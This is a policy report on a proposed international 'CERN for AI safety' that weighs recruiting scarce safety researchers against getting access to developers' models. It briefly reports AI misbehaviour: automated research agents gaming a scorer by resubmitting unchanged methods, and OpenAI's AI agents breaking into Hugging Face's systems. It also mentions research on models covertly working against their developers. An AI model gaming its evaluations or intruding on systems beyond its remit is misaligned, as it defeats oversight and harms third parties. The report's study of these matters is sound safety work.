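# A CERN for AI safety: the problems of recruiting researchers and getting access to companies' models

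## What a CERN for AI safety would be, and why people and models are its main obstacles

A "CERN for AI safety" is a proposed international institute where scientists and engineers from many countries would work on making AI reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. It would be modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, through which governments pool money and expertise for research that none of them could afford alone. The main obstacles are recruiting researchers and getting access to models. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and many already work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Those companies also own the systems that the institute would have to study.

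### CERN and the spread of its name

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. *New CERNs for a fractured world*, in CERN Courier, recounts that Europe's physicists had come out of the war divided by national loyalties, and that the United States and the Soviet Union looked set to dominate subatomic research. The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a multinational laboratory in December 1949. According to Konrad Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, eleven countries signed a first agreement a little over two years later, and the founding convention was fully ratified almost four and a half years after de Broglie's speech. At the present pace of AI development, a similar wait would span several generations of models.

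The member states pay for CERN and govern it through a council, where each has two delegates and one vote. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says CERN's main function is to provide equipment for particle physics that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive, most notably the Large Hadron Collider, an underground ring in which beams of particles collide. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build the collider over a decade.

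The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind. He argued that some problems in AI might be too complex for individual laboratories and of too little financial interest to companies such as Google and Facebook. By October 2023, shortly before the British government's first AI Safety Summit, he was applying the same argument to safety, because he thought the companies' combined efforts on it had not yielded much. Others had meanwhile used the phrase for different purposes. The European research network CLAIRE has campaigned under it since 2018, and its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, alongside research and early-stage development.

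At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, launched a programme to mobilise €200 billion for AI. In the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative*, she calls it a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". The programme includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models with around 100,000 advanced chips each, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

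It is doubtful how far the likeness to CERN goes. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and implied no role for Switzerland, CERN's host country (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). CLAIRE, by then renamed CAIRNE, was blunter, complaining that the Commission's plans fell far short of what was needed (*The European Commission is playing with words*, Science|Business). CERN, by contrast, rests on a binding treaty between governments. CERN itself has no part in any of this, and its own work on AI serves physics. In October 2026, for example, it agreed to build a model of particle collisions with the French company Mistral (Marchandon, *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, Reuters).

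### Four things people mean by it

In August 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI*, which distinguishes five concepts of a CERN for AI and finds no consistent opinion among their advocates on its form, function or purpose. RAND proposes comparing the five using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that judges an enterprise by its rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes, customers and suppliers. Suppliers are an awkward issue for a safety institute because a handful of companies would supply the models it studies.

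A rougher division, based on the body's daily work, gives four meanings. One is a shared computing facility, such as the gigafactories, where a public body provides the chips and researchers and companies bring the projects. Much of the European debate is about this kind of facility. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute*, for instance, examines whether distributed training, which trains one model across several sites, could combine European clusters that are individually too small for frontier work. It concludes that pooling would ease Europe's shortage of electrical power but not its shortage of chips.

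Other advocates want a public body that builds models itself. *Building CERN for AI*, a detailed plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years and recommends a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that EU law already provides for research partnerships. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case to mid-sized economies in general, using both CERN and Airbus as precedents.

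The most drastic version would merge the existing frontier efforts into a single project. Miles Brundage argues for this in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, and says the project should be highly secure, safe and transparent. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a facility that would host all frontier training runs, with a separate agency to monitor compliance by controlling chip imports. The 2023 TIME opinion piece *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* goes further and would make it illegal for anyone outside one multilateral consortium to pursue high-risk AI development.

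Another version of a CERN for AI is a research institute that would study how to make frontier models safe and leave building them to others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful early statement of the idea. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier defends a version of it, an international body that brings experts to one place to investigate what advanced systems can do. The rest of this report is about this kind of institute, referred to as the "central institute".

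A CERN for AI safety is defined partly by its size. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a much smaller body, with roughly fourteen resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year, and contrasts it with the billions that a CERN for AI would need. The scholars would develop concepts for governing AI, much as RAND's strategists did for nuclear deterrence. They could do this with little more than offices and a library, whereas technical safety research needs computers, engineers and, above all, models to experiment on.

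### The objects of study

A model here is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a company's computers adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model produces useful text, code or images. The finished weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. Only a few companies, called developers here, train them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

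Most people outside a developer use its models through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends an input to the developer's computers and receives the model's output, but the weights stay on the developer's computers. This is enough for some safety research. For example, outsiders can use an API to run many evaluations, which test a model's abilities and behaviour, such as whether it can write working malware or whether it misleads its users. But interpretability researchers need the weights themselves, because they study a model's internal workings by tracing the computations that turn an input into an output.

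### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from several universities and two AI developers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible international institutions for advanced AI. One would build scientific consensus, another would set standards and monitor compliance, and a third would spread access to the technology. The fourth, the AI Safety Project, would do research and be modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France.

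The Project would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers, and access to models through agreements with the leading developers. It would recruit leading experts in AI and AI safety to work together on engineering and deploying advanced systems that are reliable and harder to misuse. Its agenda would include evaluations of dangerous capabilities, training methods that reduce them, and protocols for deployed models, such as security, monitoring and accident response.

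Ho and colleagues argue for a large international project because safety is a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so it is likely to be underfunded by default, and an institution to which many parties contribute could make up some of the shortfall. They also expect that concentrating research would help, because information would travel faster within a single community and good leadership could direct effort at the most important questions. The Project's standing and equipment might even attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. This matters because the institute would then enlarge the field rather than only relocate people who already work in it.

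The Project's members need not all be governments, as CERN's are. Ho and colleagues thought the actors most concerned about frontier risks would probably start it, and named the American and British governments, the developers and civil society groups. They thought membership should widen in the long run so that countries around the world recognise and use the results. The Project would publish its safety findings for everyone. As a reward for joining, members could collectively own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

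### Two obstacles

The first obstacle is that recruiting safety researchers to the Project would take them away from the developers building frontier models. Developers need safety expertise of their own, and Ho and colleagues think it possible that safety research goes best close to frontier development. One remedy they propose is to let researchers keep their jobs at a developer while holding a second appointment, or an advisory role, at the Project.

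The other obstacle is access to models. The Project can do little without it, but people with access might copy a model or learn how to reproduce it, and a developer's business depends on preventing that. Ho and colleagues therefore think it may be difficult to negotiate adequate access. They also warn that leaks could spread dangerous technology. Restricted membership, strict information security and controlled forms of access might reduce the risk.

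They write that technical progress on safety will likely be a priority, but that it "remains to be seen" whether such a Project is the most effective way to pursue it, because of these same two problems. In their overview of what international bodies could do for the safe development and use of AI, they answer "yes" for building consensus and for setting standards, but only "maybe" for conducting safety research.

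The paper is an argument from general considerations and contains no estimate of how many researchers would move or how much access developers would grant. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked on it. They know firsthand what safety teams there do and what their employers guard, but they have a possible conflict of interest because those employers could lose staff and secrets to such an institute. Still, Chatham House, which has no models to protect, later listed the same two obstacles among its reservations.

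### Borrowed instruments

The access problem arises because a CERN for AI safety would need to study models that companies own, whereas CERN owns its accelerators. CERN's member states paid for them, its council decides what to build next, and no company has a commercial reason to keep physicists away from the beam. Once the founding governments had agreed on the money and the treaty, they had removed the main obstacle to European physicists doing this research. Secrecy was hardly an issue either, because learning how a collider works does not give a visitor one to use.

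A central institute could buy its own computers. Chatham House thinks this part might go faster than it did in physics, because data centres consist of many similar units and can grow step by step, although the specialised chips are in short supply. But the institute would also need frontier models to study, and since its purpose would be safety research, not advancing capabilities, it would be unlikely to control the most capable models itself. It would depend on developers for the models and for knowledge of the training data, design and engineering behind them, all of which developers prefer to keep to themselves. The other meanings of "CERN for AI" differ on this point.

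| Kind of "CERN for AI" | What it would own | Whose models its researchers would work on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research institute | Computers and laboratories | The developers', with their permission or under legal compulsion |
| Shared computing facility | Computers | Whatever its users bring or train there |
| Public builder of models | Computers and models | Its own, which may trail the frontier |
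| Merged frontier project | Computers and models | Its own, which would be the frontier |

A merged project would thus avoid the access problem, but it would require rival companies and their governments to give up control of their most valuable technology. A public builder would avoid the problem only to the extent that its models kept up with the companies' models. The research institute requires much less from everyone at the outset, but it has to keep asking developers for access to their models for as long as it exists.

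That dependence also affects recruitment. Chatham House points out that a public body may be a less attractive place to work if it lags in understanding and accessing the most capable systems. A researcher at a developer can usually study the newest model before the public has heard of it. If joining the central institute means waiting months for a restricted version of the same model, a good salary may not be enough to recruit them.

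## How a central institute would draw researchers from developers, and what would be lost

A central institute would recruit from a field of several hundred to about a thousand technical safety researchers. Nobody keeps a register of them, and the available counts differ most on how many work at developers.

### The size of the field

An estimate posted online in September 2025 put the technical AI safety field at about 620 full-time equivalents in 68 active organisations. Its compiler found the organisations with an AI search tool, then judged from their websites how many people at each did technical safety work. For developers, the compiler relied partly on published research agendas and results, and counted teams that worked on safety full-time. This gave 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, a total of 90, or about 15% of the field. The UK AI Security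 Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had 50, more than any developer.

Several readers thought the estimate was too low. It left out many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. A researcher at one of the listed centres said the centre had about 18 technical staff, while the estimate counted 10.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluded from the companies' staffing that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to a summary of her column, she found about 373 full-time safety staff at four developers, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. Her figure for OpenAI is thirteen times the earlier one, which six months of hiring can hardly explain. Olson probably counted safety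 jobs of many kinds, while the earlier estimate covered dedicated research teams. If her 373 replaced the earlier 90, developers would employ about 40% of the field.

Both numbers are small compared with the developers' total research staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that top AI companies employ on the order of 5,000 researchers. This is a loose extrapolation from sources such as Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 model, which lists 1,135 contributors, because Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their researchers to be counted. On that estimate, safety researchers would be about 2% of the total by the narrow count and 7% by Olson's.

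The curve fitted in the 2025 estimate shows the field growing by about 21% a year. For a field of 620, that is roughly 130 more people a year, so an institute that hired 200 would take as many people as the field adds in about eighteen months. Experienced people are scarcer still, since most of those who joined recently have worked in the field for only a few years.

### Pay and other attractions

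AISI is the existing employer most like a central institute, so its pay is a fair guide to what a public employer can offer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the maximum pay for staff below the senior leaders at £145,000 a year, about $195,000. An AISI job advert copied on the recruitment site Jobijoba divides this sum into a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, so more than half of it is a supplement for scarce skills.

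AISI also needed a special hiring process. In the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), Jade Leung, the institute's Chief Technology Adviser, says the process let it compete for specialists in demand worldwide. The commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service, has since extended the approach to other organisations. AISI and the commission both had reason to present the process as a success, but AISI did fill its posts. An international body would write its own staff rules and might not need such exceptions.

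Developers pay far more than AISI. Many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star. Even a $2 million package, the smallest that could be called "multimillion", is about ten times AISI's maximum. A central institute would need $400 million a year to pay 200 researchers that much. That is a modest part of the more than €10 billion a year budgeted in the Centre for Future Generations' plan for a CERN for AI, but it would be most of a smaller institute's budget. Governments would also have to defend paying these researchers many times more than their other scientists.

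The AISI staff who took the pay cut evidently wanted something other than money, and some described the job as a government "tour of duty". In *Reflections on AISI*, a research director who came from DeepMind calls the job a favourite, and describes AISI as the first organisation so uniformly full of people who took AI seriously and wanted to improve the world. AISI itself makes a more practical pitch to applicants, promising computing resources, priority access to top models and a close-knit team.

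Security vetting and location can deter applicants regardless of pay. AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles and sponsor their visas, but some posts require vetting. AISI tells applicants that the lighter checks usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the most thorough check ten years. This would be a serious problem for an institute meant to bring together scientists from many countries. If developers or governments demanded vetting in return for access to models, the institute might have to choose between the recruits and the models it wanted. A site near Geneva would also not suit everyone. AISI's research director, for example, is leaving for family reasons to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where several developers have their headquarters.

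### Which way people have moved

AISI has drawn senior people from developers. When it had just over 30 technical staff, it reported that they included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its research director left DeepMind in December 2023, joined AISI in April 2024 and stayed about two years. The director is now moving to a new non-profit for alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make models behave as people intend. This researcher has so far not returned to a developer, but AISI benefited only briefly.

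Non-profits recruit from the same teams. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Engels had enjoyed the work but left because of the risks he saw in superintelligent AI. His colleague Bilal Chughtai resigned soon afterwards and planned to help more people work on catastrophic risks from AI.

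Developers also hire safety researchers from one another. Andrea Vallone, who founded a research team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of safety research (The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). Such moves shift expertise between developers without changing the total they have.

A post in government can be less secure than one at a company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, lost its director Collin Burns less than a week after he took office. Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Trump administration, and reports at the time suggested that this was why he had to leave (NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*; Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, relaying a Washington Post report). His successor,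 Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation. A central institute would answer to many governments, any of which might object to a recruit's former employer.

These cases do not suggest that public bodies are draining developers. AISI had about 50 technical researchers in 2025, and not all of them came from companies. The cases do not establish a drain in the other direction either, although one would expect it from the difference in pay. Press reports are a poor sample of staff movements, because a public resignation from Anthropic is more likely to be reported than a civil servant's quiet move to a developer. But AISI's small effect is no guide to the effect of a much larger institute. If 100 researchers left developers for a central institute, that would be more than the 2025 estimate of 90 researchers at developers in total, and more than a quarter of Olson's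 373.

### What researchers can do at a developer

Ho and colleagues thought that being close to frontier development might help safety research. It gives researchers a better understanding of the processes and systems they are trying to make safe. Suppose a model misleads its users in a particular situation. An outside researcher can document the behaviour and test how often it occurs. A researcher at the developer can also find out which training data might have encouraged it, ask the engineers who designed the relevant stage of training, and repeat that stage with different data. AISI's researchers lack much of this knowledge because, according to The Star, they receive no information about how the top models are trained and created.

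A developer's staff can also study a model during training, when faults are easier to correct than after millions of people have begun to use it. Outside testers may see a model before its release, but the developer decides how early, and by then it has usually made most of the important choices.

Safety researchers inside a company can argue about those choices, including whether and in what form to release a model. AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot block a release. It is hard to know how much insiders' arguments affect decisions, and some who have left give discouraging accounts. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said the company had put new products ahead of safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote on leaving that the organisation constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most" (The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards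 Research warns of declining company values on departure*). People who leave in protest are not typical of their colleagues, most of whom stayed and may think insiders have more influence than these accounts suggest. Still, Leike and Sharma held senior posts and knew the decisions at first hand.

A researcher who leaves a company for a public institute gives up a say in that company's releases, but might gain influence over the rules for all developers, provided that governments listen to the institute. In September 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the British government's AI Taskforce on security.

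If their best safety researchers left, developers would continue to train frontier models with fewer people able to recognise a problem. Ho and colleagues propose dual appointments, and also suggest that the loss may matter less once the practice of AI safety is established and separate from research and development. Routine tests and procedures could then do part of what now depends on researchers' judgement.

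Developers might also spend less on safety research if a public institute did it for them. A company that can use the institute's findings for free has less reason to pay for its own research, and it could point to the institute when critics asked what it was doing about safety. Nobody has measured this effect, which is inferred from how public goods generally work, so it deserves less weight than the loss of staff. Companies would still need research that makes their products harder to misuse and more dependable, but they could more easily give up research on risks that are several years away or that affect everyone except their customers. The institute's work would be most useful on those risks, but that is also where developers would find it easiest to justify ending their own research.

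### What they can do elsewhere

The first argument for keeping safety researchers at a distance from developers is that a developer makes money from the models they criticise. A company's commercial interests plausibly influence its research, but this is hard to measure from outside. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or other work. The estimated share of safety work rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

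The fall at Anthropic may be an artefact. Readers pointed out that the company publishes many safety articles on a separate blog, which Finke had not searched. Their more basic objection was that developers rarely publish research that improves their frontier models, so the share of safety work among their publications reveals little about what share of their effort goes into safety. Finke calls the result an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the real question, and that description seems right.

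According to the same article, safety researchers at DeepMind whom Finke knows personally seem to report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay from an unknown number of people, but the problem is natural at a company, because a paper on a model's weaknesses can help competitors and embarrass the product team. A central institute could promise to let its staff publish their results, subject to review for dangerous details and trade secrets.

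Existing public bodies do not always offer that freedom. According to The Star, AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISI, the American agency, as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research, with staff who report to the White House. A researcher who joined such a body to escape commercial pressure would face political pressure instead. An institute with many member states might be better protected from pressure by any one government, as long as no member supplied most of its money or models.

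A central institute could hire some researchers who have already left developers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI have had high-profile resignations tied to safety in recent years (Associated Press, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development*, 2026). Hiring such people would not take staff from developers, and it would probably keep in research some who might otherwise turn to campaigning or leave the field.

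Recruits new to safety research, whom Ho and colleagues hoped an institute would attract, would be better still. There may be many candidates. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for safety work and looks for more in consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people. By comparison, MATS, an established training programme for safety researchers, has supported several hundred people since 2021. The study used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many consultants could do machine learning research, then gave some of them a trial lasting several days. Consultants who can write the code for an experiment may still need years to learn which experiments are worth doing.

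A public body can also add researchers without hiring them. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI set up with partners, had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. Grant holders can remain at their universities, so the fund takes nobody away from a developer.

### When recruitment is a net gain

Whether a central institute adds to safety research depends on where its recruits come from and what they can do once they arrive. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

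Let N be the number of recruits. The displacement share, f, is the fraction of them who would otherwise have done safety research at a developer. Newcomers to safety work who are equally able refill a share b of the posts they leave. A researcher at a developer produces one unit of value a year, and a researcher at the institute produces v. The institute then produces Nv, and developers lose Nf(1 − b), so that

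net gain = N[v − f(1 − b)].

Suppose that the institute hires 200 people, half of them from developers.

| Value at the institute (v) | Posts refilled (b) | Produced at the institute | Lost at developers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 160 | 100 | +60 |
| 0.4 | none | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| 0.4 | half | 80 | 50 | +30 |

The institute is worthwhile on this measure if v exceeds f(1 − b). If half the recruits come from developers and no posts are refilled, a researcher at the institute must be more than half as productive as one at a developer. If newcomers refill half the posts, the researcher must be more than a quarter as productive. Only people new to safety research count as newcomers, because a developer that hires from a university's safety group leaves a vacancy at the university. Refilling posts also takes time, so an institute might show a loss in its first years and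 a gain later.

Access to models affects v. Suppose a researcher at the institute would produce 0.8 with all the access the work required, but developers refuse the access needed for half of the projects. If those projects yield nothing, v falls to 0.4, and the net gain of 60 becomes a loss of 20, even though the institute has the same staff, salaries and computers. The recruitment problem therefore cannot be settled separately from the access problem, and it matters which kinds of access each project needs.

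Poor access would probably also change f, because researchers at developers would be the least willing to come. If only a tenth of the 200 recruits came from developers and none of their old posts were refilled, the net gain would again be 60, even at v = 0.4. An institute with limited access might therefore do better to train newcomers than to compete for developers' senior staff. But newcomers would know less about frontier models, so 0.4 may be too high for them.

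The formula leaves out several things, and most of these omissions overstate the institute's benefit. It assumes that recruits who do not come from developers would otherwise have produced no safety research. If 50 of the 200 had been producing 0.8 each at universities or non-profits, the gain of 60 in the first row would shrink to 20. The formula also omits any cuts developers might make to their own programmes in response. Losing 60 safety posts, only about a sixth of the safety staff in Olson's count, would cancel the first row's entire gain of 60.

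But v could also exceed 1, because an institute that published everything would let every developer use results that might otherwise have stayed inside one company. Some critics think developers' safety work is worth so little that almost any alternative would be better. One reader of Finke's article claimed that the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams. Few researchers would go that far, but the disagreement is about the unit the formula counts in, so better headcounts cannot resolve it.

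### If machines do part of the research

All of this assumes that safety research needs many skilled people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that progress on alignment is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Several of them work at Anthropic, where access to its models is not the obstacle. But they also built AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task, and reported that these outperformed human researchers on one open problem.

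*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the idea to ten common faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and spent about 30 minutes training a small model on one advanced chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

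For each fault, Chen and colleagues scored methods on three to five public benchmarks, or standard tests. On each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test alone. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count. The researchers also kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the improvements were real.

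The leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten faults in that hidden test. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the safety gap, depending on the fault. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to get a higher score by chance.

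For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours, and together they proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea made no difference to the agents' results.

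Chen and colleagues warn against treating the comparison between agents and human researchers as a direct contest. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than the volunteers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%. Anthropic also sells the model that did the work. The fairest reading is that the results support the division of labour Chen and colleagues prefer, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

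If such agents become common, a central institute could do some kinds of research with far fewer people. Running more agents would not take anyone away from a developer, so f in the formula would be zero for this work and the net gain would depend only on v. Access to models would then be the scarcer resource. The main experiments by Chen and colleagues needed little access because they used small models whose weights anyone can download. But they also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Only Anthropic could supply that early version, so a central institute without access to it could not repeat the experiment, even with thousands of agents.

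The institute would still need experienced people for problems without a reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. AI agents' work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. The more work agents produced, the more there would be to check for the few people able to find such errors, many of whom now work for developers.

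Agents would also make the institute more dependent on developers, since it would be renting its workforce from the companies whose models it studied. NDTV reports that in June 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. A similar order could suddenly cut off a European institute from both the models it studied and the agents doing most of its research.

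## Sharing researchers instead of hiring them away

CERN faced a version of the recruitment problem. Hiring everyone who works on its experiments would have taken many particle physicists away from Europe's universities and national laboratories, but CERN borrows most of them instead. A central AI safety institute could try something similar, either by sharing safety researchers with developers or by sending its own staff to work at those companies.

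### CERN's users

CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff, who mainly build and run the machines, and more than 10,000 "users", visiting scientists who do most of the physics. Users stay on the payroll of their university or national laboratory and come to Geneva for anything from a few days to several years. CERN's *Personnel Statistics 2019* (2020) lists them under "associated members of the personnel", a separate category from staff and fellows. CERN pays staff a salary but offers associated members only a subsistence allowance towards the high local cost of living, according to slides on its five-yearly pay review.

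The home university loses very little when its particle physicists work at CERN. It employs them to do particle physics and has no large collider of its own, so their time at CERN goes to the university's own research. A safety researcher at an AI developer, by contrast, already works where the newest models are, and would be away from them while at a central institute.

Sharing therefore saves less labour than one might expect. If 200 researchers from developers each spend half their time at the institute and nobody makes up the lost hours, the effect is the same as hiring 100 full-time researchers away from developers. The formula in the previous section then gives a net gain of 100(v − 1), where v is the value of an hour at the institute relative to an hour at a developer. If v is 0.8, the arrangement loses 20 units of value a year. If v is 1.2, perhaps because every developer can use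 the results, it gains 20.

However, a developer that shares a researcher still has someone in the building for half the week who knows its models and can recognise a problem, a benefit that a count of hours leaves out. The developer would lose that person altogether if the institute hired them outright.

### Dual appointments

Ho and colleagues do not spell out the terms of the dual appointments they propose, and those terms would be hard to write. A developer's contract normally gives it the rights to what its employees invent, while the institute would want to publish. The simplest solution would be for the institute to own whatever the researcher produced on the institute's time and computers. But the developer would still want to check drafts for trade secrets. Since the researcher would be useful mainly because of what they had learned at the developer, this review could come close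 to a veto over what the institute published.

Some researchers already work for both universities and AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, one of Ho's co-authors, is listed on their paper under the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and OpenAI, for which she was an independent contractor. An academic who does contract work for a company can drop the contract and still have a job. But the institute's dual appointees would more likely depend on a developer for most of their income, and might own shares in it.

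That would disqualify them from some of the institute's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A dual appointee could hardly meet this standard when judging their own employer's models. They would also have a conflict of interest when judging a competitor's models, and the competitor would probably refuse them access. OpenAI, for example, has little reason to give an unreleased model to someone who also works part-time at Google DeepMind.

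Dual appointments are more promising for work that doesn't require confidential information, such as designing tests or training methods on models that anyone can download. An advisory role would be easier still to arrange, because an adviser who comes for a few days a year doesn't need to see confidential files or share in the results, but it would add very little research.

### Secondments

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation full-time for a fixed period, often a year or two, and keeps their job open. The developer would remain the legal employer, but the institute would direct the work and, under a sensible agreement, own the results. If the developer kept paying the salary, this could also get round the pay gap between companies and public bodies. But the developer would then be subsidising the institute and could stop whenever it disliked the results.

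Secondees could work with the institute's staff every day, which half-time appointees may find difficult. Secondees would also take the institute's methods back to the developer, so the developer would benefit from lending its staff.

The return to the old employer is also the main weakness. A researcher who expects to go back in eighteen months has reason to avoid embarrassing the company, and its competitors would expect the researcher to take back whatever they had seen of the competitors' models. The institute could require a waiting period before secondees return to related work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool off periods" among the rules for outsiders the company admits. But few people would accept a temporary post if it kept them out of their permanent one for another year.

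A secondee would therefore probably have to choose between seeing competitors' models and returning to their employer on schedule. Most developers would insist on the return, which would leave secondees with much the same material as dual appointees: open models, the institute's own experiments and whatever their employer agrees to share.

### Outsiders in the building

Embedded evaluators move the other way. They are employed by an outside organisation but work inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff. Of the three arrangements, this is the closest to CERN's, because the researchers keep their employer and travel to the equipment they need. But the developer would take CERN's role and the central institute that of a visiting university, so the developer would decide who came in and what they could use.

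An investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 gave an early indication of how sharing researchers might work. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI safety. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first, and that two further invitations brought the total to six days.

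Three people with six days on site could not read all the material. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. He also said there were no good methods for understanding what many AI agents working together are doing and why. More days on site would have reduced the team's reliance on agents but would not have supplied these methods, which a central institute could work on without anyone's permission.

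Outsiders have usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem in this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the gravest risks come from models a company uses internally long before the public sees them, and that much depends on the company's own procedures, which nobody can test from outside.

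### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made embedded evaluators the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would do the same. At the end of the month, the largest American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

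Apollo Research welcomed the pledges, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over the companies' decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators check developers' specific safety claims, much as auditors check accounts, and publicly report whether the claims held up.

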